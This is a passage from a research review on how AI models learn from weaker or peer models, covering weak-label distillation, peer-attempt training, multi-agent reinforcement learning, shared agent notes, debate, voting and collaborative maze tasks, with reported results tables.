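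*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two imaginary worlds that differ only in the correct answers. The student disagrees with its labeller by 1 in both, but its error is 3 lower than the labeller's in one world and 1 higher in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal which world we are in, and therefore whether the student is more accurate than its labeller, though a few correct labels can help.

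The bound can also fail on real data. Charikar and colleagues tested it on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using eight labellers of different sizes. All eight students exceeded the ideal bound, by 0.04 to 0.17. The best student had an average error of 1.07, while its bound, the labeller's error minus the disagreement, was 0.90. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a real student trains on limited data and may be unable to represent the correct function. A second version of the theorem adds terms for both. The labeller with the lowest bound still produced the best student, but calculating the bound requires knowing each labeller's true error.

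### When labeller and student make different mistakes

A labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors the student will learn. Li and Cai give an example in which two sets of labellers have the same average squared error, 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6. The student with the larger error can reproduce most of its labellers' mistakes.

For language models, Goel and colleagues tested a related idea, that students gain more when their labellers make different mistakes from their own. They measure similarity by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For yes-or-no questions, the basic version is

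$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, and $\kappa$ is 0. The labeller is right and the student wrong on 16% of questions. If they agree on 84% instead, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and that share falls to 8%, so the labeller has half as much to teach even though it is just as accurate. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, on questions with more than two options, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

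Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, students gained much less when their mistakes resembled their labellers' mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy between the two models explain part of this. With those held fixed, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. The researchers could not test whether similarity caused the smaller gains, because they had no way to make a model's mistakes less similar without changing its ability.

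Goel and colleagues looked for a transfer of knowledge more directly, using test questions that the labeller got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which they attribute to knowledge from the labeller. Some of these correct answers could come from ordinary variation, since two training runs of one model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. Training another copy on correct labels and testing it on the same questions would show how many.

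If different mistakes do help, progress in AI may make this kind of teaching less useful. Among 130 language models tested on two benchmarks, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. The overlap in failures between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 on *Puzzling-Bench* suggests that current models share mistakes too. A labeller that shares the student's mistakes can teach it less, and its labels reinforce those mistakes. Without a verifier, people could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that both are right.

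### Learning from unmarked attempts

A complete attempt at a problem may contain useful steps even if its final answer is wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation*, train a model on such attempts without checking any answers. The "peers" are other attempts by the same model at the same problem, so the results don't directly show what a weaker agent could teach a stronger one.

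The method looks for changes that two attempts both support:

1. The model writes four attempts at a problem. Two serve as peers, and the model trains on the other two.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads part of a training attempt and predicts the next token. It does this with no extra text, with each peer attempt in its prompt, and with an attempt at an unrelated problem.
3. For each possible token, the method measures how much each peer attempt raised or lowered its log-probability compared with the unrelated attempt, and then subtracts the average change.
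4. If both peers moved the token in the same direction, the method keeps the smaller change. If they moved it in opposite directions, it keeps neither.
5. It applies the remaining changes to the prediction made with no extra text, and the student trains towards the result.

If $q_0(v)$ is the frozen model's original probability for token $v$ and $r(v)$ is the change that both peers support, the target is

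$$q(v)\propto q_0(v)\,e^{r(v)}.$$

Changes of +2.0 and +0.5 give $r=+0.5$, while +2.0 and −0.5 give $r=0$. Comparing against an unrelated attempt is meant to remove the effect of having any worked solution in the prompt.

In one example, the task was to count the ones in the binary forms of the numbers from 0 to 127. These numbers need seven binary digits, but the student was about to write that they have eight. The frozen model gave "7" a probability of 18% on its own and over 99% when shown either peer's attempt. Both peers had used seven digits but then made arithmetic errors and reached wrong final answers. When the researchers changed only that token and let the model continue without the peer attempts, it reached the correct answer.

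Qwen3-4B's average score on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 rose from 19.1% to 45.5%. Ordinary GRPO with an answer key reached only 21.9%. But the result is fragile. The score fell to 31.9% when training ran twice as long, and reached only 22.2% without a cap on how much each possible token could add to the loss. The model's answers also became about 60% longer. Qwen3 models have a separate mode for long reasoning, which the researchers switched off, so part of the gain may come from recovering a skill the model already had.

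Chen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from wrong attempts. They used an answer key to sort the peers into pairs, then trained a separate model on each kind of pair. The scores are percentages.

| Peer attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average | Groups sampled to find 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40.0 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 3,088 |
| One correct, one incorrect | 45.8 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 8,560 |
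| Both incorrect | 49.4 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 9,360 |

Chen and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the three models trained on different problems and different amounts of text, so it doesn't establish that wrong attempts teach more than right ones. Pairs of wrong attempts come mostly from problems that the model finds hard, and harder problems may be better practice. The model trained with wrong pairs also trained on 15% more text than the one trained with correct pairs. On AIME 2025, the order was reversed. Peers of the same maximum length, chosen without regard to correctness, gave an average of 41.1%. A fairer test would use only problems with at least two right and two wrong attempts, and vary which pair the frozen model reads.

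The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal from attempts whose final answers are all wrong. Whether a weaker model's attempts would work as well is untested. Two attempts by one model can share a mistake, which the method would then keep. Attempts from different models might share fewer mistakes, but that advantage would shrink if capable models increasingly fail in the same ways.

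## Advice and recorded experience between acting agents

An agent that plays a game or handles a bank customer's request makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. So besides sharing finished answers, a peer can recommend the next action, share its whole policy (the rule it uses to choose actions), pass on records of individual steps or, if both agents are language models, leave written notes. But an action that works for a peer may not work for a learner with different abilities.

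### Following a peer's choice of action

Wu and Zeng (2022), in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described agents that each learn in a separate environment and exchange only knowledge. Those agents all used the same learning algorithm. Wu, Zeng and Mu (2025), in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, extended the idea to three agents with different algorithms: PPO, A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) and ACER (Actor-Critic with Experience Replay). Each agent plays its own copy of the same Atari game, and the agents regularly send one another their current models and scores. At every step, an agent runs all three models on its own game and chooses an action by one of three rules:

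- Addition adds up the three models' probabilities for each action and takes the action with the highest total.
- Multiplication multiplies the probabilities instead, so one model can almost veto an action.
- The combination rule considers only peers with a higher score than the learner. Among these, it picks the peer whose actions lead to the most promising states, and follows that peer if it is confident enough.

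Suppose the three models give "jump" probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.02, and "duck" probabilities of 0.08, 0.40 and 0.60. Adding the probabilities favors jumping (1.32 against 1.08), while multiplying them favors ducking (0.019 against 0.007). In a game with six actions, the combination rule counts a peer as confident if the peer gives its action a probability above about 24%.

The combination rule also lets an agent adopt a peer's model outright when it has followed that peer for at least half of a batch of steps and the peer has the highest score in the group. The leading agent always acts on its own judgement because no agent ranks above it. Addition and multiplication, by contrast, give weaker agents a full vote on the leader's actions.

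Wu and colleagues tested agents on 43 games, with four runs of each. In 96% of the 129 combinations of agent and game, the agent learned faster in the group than alone, and in 72% it learned over 100 times faster. The 72% includes the 41% in which the agent training alone never reached the group agent's best score. These figures use whichever rule worked best for each agent in each game, which nobody would know in advance. The table shows the number of games in which each agent did better in the group than alone after 700,000 steps.

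| Agent | Best of the three rules | Combination rule only | Multiplication only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACER | 41 | 37 | 29 |
| A2C | 39 | 18 | 33 |
| PPO | 36 | 12 | 30 |

Wu and colleagues don't report separate results for the best agent in each group. ACER's scores are on a different scale, but we can compare PPO with A2C. When each trained alone, PPO was ahead in 37 games at this point, so it was usually the stronger agent. In 28 games, PPO scored lower with the combination rule than it did alone, and in only 12 did it score higher. It may have caught up later, because in 32 games it reached its best group score in fewer steps than it needed alone.

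PPO did better with multiplication, even though that rule lets weaker agents influence its actions. But the scores appear to come from training games, in which all three models help choose each action. The scores may therefore measure how well the models play together, not whether PPO itself improved.

### When a peer's action is impossible

The three Atari agents could all press the same buttons, but Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards*, studied two agents with different abilities. Each had to find its way through its own copy of a maze, and only one could open a door to a 20% shorter route. The only reward from the maze came at the goal, so neither agent had any indication along the way of whether to follow the other. The less capable agent could learn to head for the door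 it couldn't open, and the more capable agent could learn to take the longer route.

Their solution was to share a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and to tell it which agent it was assessing. The critic gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a value $Q(s,a)$. It then averages over only the actions that agent $x$ can take, weighted by how often the agent would choose them:

$$V_x(s)=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A_x}\pi_x(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

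Suppose opening the door is worth 0.9 and turning back is worth 0.7. If the skilled agent opens the door 80% of the time, being in front of it is worth 0.86 to that agent but only 0.7 to the other. The agents can share what they learn about the rest of the maze without either one learning the wrong value for the door.

Sharing a curiosity reward is riskier. This reward encourages agents to visit new places. If agents share it, each earns less for exploring where the other has already been, which can discourage an agent from exploring the area that contains its own best route.

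### Sending only the surprising steps

Agents can also share transitions, which are records of single steps: the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had each agent send only the transitions that surprised it most. Their measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error,

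$$\big|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big|,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount on future reward. If an agent expected a value of 2, received a reward of 5 and reached a situation worth 3, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the error is 5 + 2.7 − 2 = 5.7. The agent shares the transition if its error would rank among, say, the top 10% of its last 1,500. The other agents add it to their stores of past experience and train on it as usual.

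In Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a target, total reward after 800,000 steps was 181 when agents shared no experience and 455 when they shared selectively. Sharing between 1% and 10% of transitions worked best. By the end of training, sharing every transition gave slightly less reward than sharing none. Sharing a small random selection gave no significant gain.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested Shared Experience Actor-Critic, which Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht introduced in 2020. It shares every transition and uses importance weights to correct for differences between agents. In Pursuit, it took roughly ten times as long as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own method to reach similar performance. Because the two methods use different learning algorithms, the version of their own method that shared everything is a better test of whether selective sharing helps.

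None of these experiments tested agents of unequal ability. All the agents saw the same kinds of things and could take the same actions, and the sender's surprise was used to estimate the receiver's. That estimate is doubtful when one agent is much better, since a beginner is surprised by many things an expert already predicts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect their rule to work when agents differ completely, and suggest using the receiver's error instead. Wu and colleagues found that sharing the experience of less advanced agents with a more advanced one could cause the more advanced agent to fail to learn.

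### How much a swarm can share

Amico and colleagues trained eight identical language models, which performed best when half of their training questions came with a peer's answers. Total reward was then 94% higher than without sharing, compared with 52% higher when a quarter of the questions came with a peer's answers. Sharing on more than half of the questions also gave worse results than sharing on half.

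The researchers also ran a public trial of the method, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), in which thousands of volunteers trained different kinds of models on their own computers. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds. The stronger Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well alone as in the swarm. Amico and colleagues suspect that the stronger models gained nothing because participants picked shared attempts at random, including many that carried no training signal. The trial can't rule out that these models had little to learn from weaker peers.

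### Notes between language-model agents

Agents built on language models can write down what they have learned for another model to read. Several 2026 experiments test this kind of teaching from weaker to stronger models and the reverse.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used 97 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated bank customer. An agent tried each task four times and wrote a rule after each try, and a different model then read the finished collection of rules. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents short lessons from other kinds of programming task. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, and kept a new version of a skill only if it raised the score on a set of validation tasks. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) passed notes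 from a larger model to a smaller one.

The table gives success rates in per cent. In the first five rows, a stronger model reads a weaker model's notes.

| Reader | Writer | Task | No notes | Writer's notes | Reader's own notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large | Banking | 24.8 | 31.4 | 39.7 | Tablan and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Coding | 51.5 | 51.8 | 54.3 | Kim and colleagues |
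| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder | Coding | 51.5 | 52.8 | 54.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Mathematics | 33.9 | 73.1 | 56.7 | Tang and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Qwen-3.5-4B | Mathematics | 33.0 | 67.5 | – | Tang and colleagues |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 | Banking | 6.4 | 28.9 | 17.0 | Tablan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Coding | 48.6 | 50.1 | 51.1 | Kim and colleagues |
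| Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5-mini | Coding | 40.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Qwen-3.6-27B | Spreadsheets | 24.3 | 50.5 | – | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics and code | 57.1 | 55.0 | 59.8 | Chang and colleagues |

The stronger model scored higher with a weaker model's notes in every case, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the banking experiment, an agent that failed a task saw the correct sequence of actions before it wrote its rule, and the agent given the notes then attempted the same 97 tasks. Mistral Large's notes may therefore have helped Claude Sonnet 5 mainly by passing on parts of the answer key, which a weak agent can do as well as a strong one. Tablan and colleagues also work for a company that makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once.

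The banking figures also understate how much better Sonnet's own notes were. The 39.7% is an average over four tries, the first of which started with an empty collection. On the fourth try, Sonnet solved 48 of the 97 tasks (49%), compared with 31% using Mistral's notes. Mistral solved 24% on its own fourth try, so it benefited less from Sonnet's notes than it appears to in the table.

Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because their lessons came from different benchmarks and the agents wrote them without an answer key. GPT-5-mini gained 2.8 points from its own lessons and 0.3 and 1.3 points from weaker models' lessons, though these two smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

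The exception is the mathematics result, where a model with 4 billion parameters wrote better instructions for Gemma-4-31B than Gemma wrote for itself. The test problems were new, although the system had used known answers to develop the skill. A few pages of instructions are unlikely to contain enough new mathematics to double a score, so they more likely explain how to approach this type of question. When Kim and colleagues examined why notes helped, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing the result. A weak agent might discover and write down a good habit that it can't follow reliably, and a stronger agent could then make better use of it.

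Few experiments have tested whether a stronger agent learns from a weaker agent's notes, and fewer have compared those notes with the stronger agent's own. In a convincing test, both agents would write notes from the same number of attempts, without seeing solutions, and the stronger agent would then try new tasks with each set of notes.

### Why an expert's notes can fail

Notes from a stronger model sometimes lower a weaker model's performance. With notes from the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a coding benchmark fell from 42.7% to 34.1%, and Llama-3-8B's score on MATH500 fell from 27.4% to 18.8%.

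One explanation is that experts leave out what they do automatically. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, propose that a strong model fills in steps the instructions leave out, while a weak model skips them. They compared the two models' behaviour and rewrote the instructions to include the missing steps. Both agents improved, although nobody had adapted the instructions to the strong one.

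*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports a similar limit in robot control. Notes by GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Astra always closed the gripper fully on a lifted object without writing this in its notes, and unstated habits like this didn't carry over to the other models.

Chang and colleagues improved the performance of both a weaker and a stronger model by comparing their attempts at the same problem. The stronger model writes a note on what separates the better attempt from the worse. The better attempt is usually the stronger model's, but the weaker model's is used instead if it succeeds and the stronger model's fails. With these notes, Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 57.1% to 71.6%, and Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 70.8% to 79.6%.

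The larger model reached 77.4% when it wrote notes by comparing two of its own attempts, so most of its gain didn't depend on the weaker model. The weaker model's attempts added about two points, and we can't tell how much of that came from the weaker model's successes and how much from its mistakes.

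## Working on a task together

An agent that reads a peer's notes still gives its own answer, but when several agents have to agree on one answer, the weaker ones can outvote the stronger one or talk it out of a correct answer. This kind of exchange doesn't change any agent's parameters, so working together improves accuracy only if the group does better than the stronger agent would alone.

### How much a vote should count

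Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely in advance. Agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is correct, and the agents make their errors independently. If the answer is yes, the probability of a particular set of votes is the product of $p_i$ for every agent that votes yes and $1-p_i$ for every agent that votes no. If the answer is no, the two factors swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

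$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\sum_i v_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $v_i$ is +1 for a yes vote and −1 for a no vote. The best rule is therefore to weight each vote by $\log(p/(1-p))$ and pick the side with the larger total. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of log 4, about 1.39. An agent that is right 65% of the time gets about 0.62, and one that guesses gets 0.

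With two agents, the stronger one has the larger weight, so it always decides. The weaker agent's vote alone can't make the answer more accurate, but it does indicate how much to trust that answer. If the 80% agent and the 65% agent agree, they are right 88% of the time. If they disagree, the stronger one is right only 68% of the time, so the question may be worth more attempts.

Several weaker agents can together outweigh a stronger one. Two agents that are each right 65% of the time have a total weight of 1.24, less than the stronger agent's 1.39, but three have 1.86. When all three oppose the stronger agent, they are right 62% of the time. That happens on only about 9% of questions, so their votes raise accuracy from 80% to just 82%. Counting every vote equally can lower accuracy. A plain majority of one 80% agent and two 65% agents is right just under 79% of the time.

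Correlated errors further weaken the case for the weaker agents. Suppose the three weaker agents all give the same answer on some questions, as copies of one model might, and answer independently on the rest. They are still right 65% of the time on both kinds of question. If the first kind makes up more than about 12% of questions, even a unanimous vote should no longer overrule the stronger agent. Goel and colleagues found that language models often share mistakes, so three agreeing models may provide little more evidence than one.

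Having more possible answers strengthens the case for trusting weaker agents when they agree, because agents with independent errors rarely pick the same wrong answer. With five options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, two agreeing agents that are each right 65% of the time should outweigh one that is right 80% of the time. In practice, wrong answers often cluster on the most tempting option, which makes agreement weaker evidence.

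A single weaker agent therefore has to contribute more than a vote. It might point out a condition the stronger agent missed or an error in its arithmetic. This helps only if the stronger agent can tell good reasons from bad ones.

### When debate lowers accuracy

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each agent first answered alone. In two further rounds, it read the others' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. The group's final answer was the one most agents gave after the last round. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by a vote on the first answers and by the vote after debate.

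| Group | CommonsenseQA, vote | After debate | MMLU, vote | After debate | GSM8K, vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | 74.8 | – | 82.6 | – | 93.2 | – |
| Llama alone | 57.0 | – | 55.6 | – | 76.4 | – |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
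| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 58.8 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 | 65.4 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 43.6 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 57.8 | 87.6 | 84.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in several groups where the stronger model had the majority. Two Llamas and one Mistral lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every test. But three Llamas debating among themselves also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so about half of the mixed group's loss may not come from the weaker partner. Two GPTs and one Mistral lost 0.4 to 2.2 points, which is no more than the typical standard error of these scores.

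Debate helped in some groups where GPT was outnumbered. When GPT was grouped with two Llamas, debate raised the group's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K, probably because GPT's reasoning sometimes led a Llama to switch to the right answer. But the group did worse than GPT alone. Only one of the 15 results for groups that mixed GPT with weaker models beat GPT's solo score, by 1.4 points.

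Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reliably reduce the changes from right to wrong.

A larger pair of models had the same problem. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) paired Qwen3-32B with Llama-3.3-70B. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen scored 85.5% alone and Llama 85.0%, but the pair scored 81.0% after debate. On 80% of the questions where the two first disagreed and one was right, at least one model still had the wrong answer at the end, including cases where they kept disagreeing.

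Adding a third agent or a judge helped. On the harder MMLU-Pro, two Qwens and one Llama scored 73.0%, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. Three Qwens scored 72.1%, so most of the gain came from more attempts and discussion, and replacing one Qwen with Llama added less than a point. With a separate copy of Qwen as judge, Qwen and Llama scored 72.3%, compared with 71.1% for two Qwens.

### Whether agents can judge reasons

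Logic puzzles make it easier to see how each agent responds to an argument. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), three agents had to work out which characters in a puzzle always told the truth, which always lied and which could do either. Each agent proposed a full solution, and the group then discussed one character at a time. After each discussion, every agent could revise its answer for that character.

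The agents' average accuracy rose during debate from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters, and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight. None of the study's six controlled comparisons tested one agent reconsidering the puzzle alone for the same number of turns, so some of the gain may come from going through the characters one by one. Wu and colleagues also found that the strongest member's reasoning ability limited what a group could achieve.

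The agents differed greatly in how they responded to a majority. When gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of the weaker models, was part of a wrong majority, it changed to the right answer only 3.6% of the time. Two stronger models, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini, did so 34% and 30% of the time. These changes were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a correct final solution.

Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the soundness of each argument. On puzzles with eight characters, teammates ended up right 80% of the time when gpt-5-mini gave a good argument and 93% of the time when the weaker gpt-4.1-mini gave one. The researchers conclude that weaker models judge the quality of arguments poorly. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because a strong model's teammates are weaker on average than a weak model's, and weaker teammates make more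 mistakes whatever they read.

The type of question probably helps explain why debate did so much better here than in the tests by Wynn and colleagues. An agent can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle against the characters' statements, but it often has no such way to check an answer to a common-sense question. The results from Wynn and colleagues show a similar pattern, with debate lowering accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups but raising it on GSM8K's arithmetic problems in six of the ten.

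### Who answers first

In the debates described so far, every agent formed its first answer independently. In other systems, agents answer one after another, so only the first answer is independent. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this arrangement in *When Order Matters* with ten pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. Each group had one strong agent and two copies of the weak one. The agents took four turns each on multiple-choice questions before a majority vote.

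The strong models averaged 62.3% alone and the weak ones 41.3%. The groups reached 68.8% when the strong agent answered first and 66.4% when it answered last. Order affected whose answer the group chose much more than it affected the group's score. On questions where the two sides' solo answers differed and the group settled on one of them, it chose the strong agent's answer 80% of the time if that agent went first and 59% if it went last. Going last reduced the strong agent's influence less when the capability gap was wider.

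These groups beat the strong model working alone, but almost none of the mixed groups that included GPT-4o-mini did. However, the solo score comes from one answer, while a debate contains twelve messages, four from the strong agent. A fairer control would give the strong agent four turns by itself to answer and revise.

Xu and colleagues then tried to offset the disadvantage of having the strong agent go last by changing how agreeable the agents were. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points when they told the strong agent to be less agreeable and fell by 5.1 points when they told it to be more agreeable. When they also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent won more disagreements (71% instead of 68%), but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The difference is small, but it suggests that the weak agents' objections were sometimes right. Letting the strong agent go first was simpler and still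 gave the highest accuracy.

### When each agent has half the information

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, designed a task in which the stronger agent can't ignore its partner, as it could on an ordinary exam question. Two agents each get a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies show the whole maze. The agents can exchange messages in any format but must agree on every move. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts their route.

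If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, they score

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The score can be negative if the agents wander away from the goal.

Most models solved these mazes less well when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent received both halves. Pairing a strong model with a weaker one usually lowered the score further, and how much depended on which agent wrote the first message.

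| First agent | Second agent | Score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| gpt-5 | gpt-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| gpt-5 | gpt-5-nano | 0.82 | 65% |
| gpt-5-nano | gpt-5 | 0.73 | 51% |
| gpt-5-nano | gpt-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |

The conversations suggest why it mattered whether o3 or gpt-4.1-mini began. When o3 began, it defined a coordinate system, described its half of the maze, gave the agents' positions and asked for the missing cells. When gpt-4.1-mini began, it explained little more than what the symbols meant. In the example that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 then partly copied this style. It still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to assemble the full map, and the agents worked out their route one move at a time.

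Without a shared map, neither agent can plan a whole route. Across 53 pairings, conversations in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for the rest. Stronger models plan ahead more often, so planning doesn't explain all of the difference. However, sharing information was still associated with higher scores after the researchers controlled for the models' strength and family.

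In another experiment, o3 sent one message at the start, then a second copy of the weak model took its place, and the two weak agents finished the maze. They did substantially better than a weak pair without that message. o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given them the solution, so it must have helped by establishing how to describe the maze. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak agents worked less well the longer they had been talking. An owner who can use only a few messages from a strong model should therefore use them at the start.

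A stronger partner doesn't always help. The small gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and about the same with gpt-4.1, which scored 0.55 with a copy of itself. Flash-lite scored between 0.61 and 0.71 with gemini-2.5-flash, a stronger model from the same family. In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a strong and a weak agent together did worse than two weak ones on some tasks. They think weak agents ignore or misread the strong agents' complex explanations.

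The opposite may also happen, with a partner that looks weaker improving the result. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 and two copies of gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.76, but the mixed pair scored 0.86 when gemini-2.5-flash began the conversation. The 0.48 is partly an artefact of the scoring, which couldn't handle the Claude copies sometimes splitting up to explore separately. The mixed pair's gain over the Gemini pair could also be due to chance.

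### Why a solo score may not predict a contribution

If some good solvers are poor partners, we need to measure how much a model adds to a group. *Compositional RL* does this by running the group with and without the model:

$$\text{contribution of }i=\text{score of the full group}-\text{score of the group without }i.$$

The study covers five pools of three to eight models, twelve ways of combining them and twelve sets of tasks. The methods fall into three types: sending each question to one model, having the models discuss it, and training components or models to work together. In 12 of the 15 pairings of a pool with a method type, a model's solo score had no statistically significant relationship with its contribution. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29.

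A weak model can contribute more than a strong one even if every agent behaves sensibly. Suppose two strong models both solve the same 80 problems out of 100, and a weak model solves 30, including 10 that the others fail. A group that always recognises a right answer solves 90. It still solves 90 if either strong model is removed, but only 80 without the weak model. If a model's contribution is the drop in the group's score when it is removed, the weak model contributes 10 problems and each strong model contributes none. The paper checked its results against the Shapley value, which averages a model's contribution over every order in which the group could be assembled and so gives strong models some credit in cases like this. The two measures were correlated.

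Solo ability probably matters more than the low correlations suggest. Each data point combines one model, one task and one method, so the correlations mix differences between models with differences between tasks. On an easy task, every model has a high solo score, but removing one lowers the group's score only slightly. This could hide a tendency for better models to contribute more on any given task. Each contribution is also the difference between two noisy scores, and the noise pulls the correlations towards zero. The low correlations are still a good reason to test a group before using it, but they don't justify ignoring ability when choosing its members.

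### Training for partnership

Models can also learn to work better with other models. *Compositional RL* trained Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, in a group with three larger frozen models, and rewarded it for the group's answer. This raised the group's average score over eight tasks by 4.0 to 5.4 points compared with leaving Qwen untrained, depending on how the models worked together.

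The fairer comparison is with the same model trained on its own answers and then placed in the group. Group training beat the better of two such solo methods by 3.2 and 3.6 points in two arrangements, but by only 1.1 when the models debated. Solo training sometimes made the model a worse partner. One version gained 6.2 points alone on a multilingual test but lowered the group's score on it by 3.6. The main results don't include the three larger models working without Qwen, so they show that Qwen became a better partner but not how much it helped the larger models.

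Tandem RLVR, Jiao and colleagues' method for training a stronger model alongside a weaker one, starts with two identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The junior copy stays frozen, while the senior learns and so becomes stronger. They write each solution together, and a coin flip at the start of each new word decides which one continues. The senior trains with ordinary GRPO, but only on the tokens it wrote.

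Letting the models switch at any word boundary makes it hard for the senior to keep its partner from contributing. If they could switch only between sentences, the senior could keep control by writing very long ones. Mathematical notation can continue for many tokens without a new word, so the method also flips the coin again after 32 tokens without one.

The researchers then tested each trained model alone and with the junior. When paired, the two alternated after each reasoning step. Each score is the percentage of competition problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four benchmarks.

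| How the senior trained | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% |
| GRPO, stopped after as many steps as tandem training | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for moving away from the junior | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% |
| Tandem RLVR | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% |

Tandem training lowered the senior's score when it worked alone by 0.71 points, well within the standard error of about two points. With the junior, the senior scored 2.34 points higher than the model trained with GRPO. This difference is about as large as the standard error of each score, but tandem training also did better in a more sensitive, problem-by-problem comparison on three of the benchmarks. Reaching the chosen checkpoint took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8, because both models had to run at every token.

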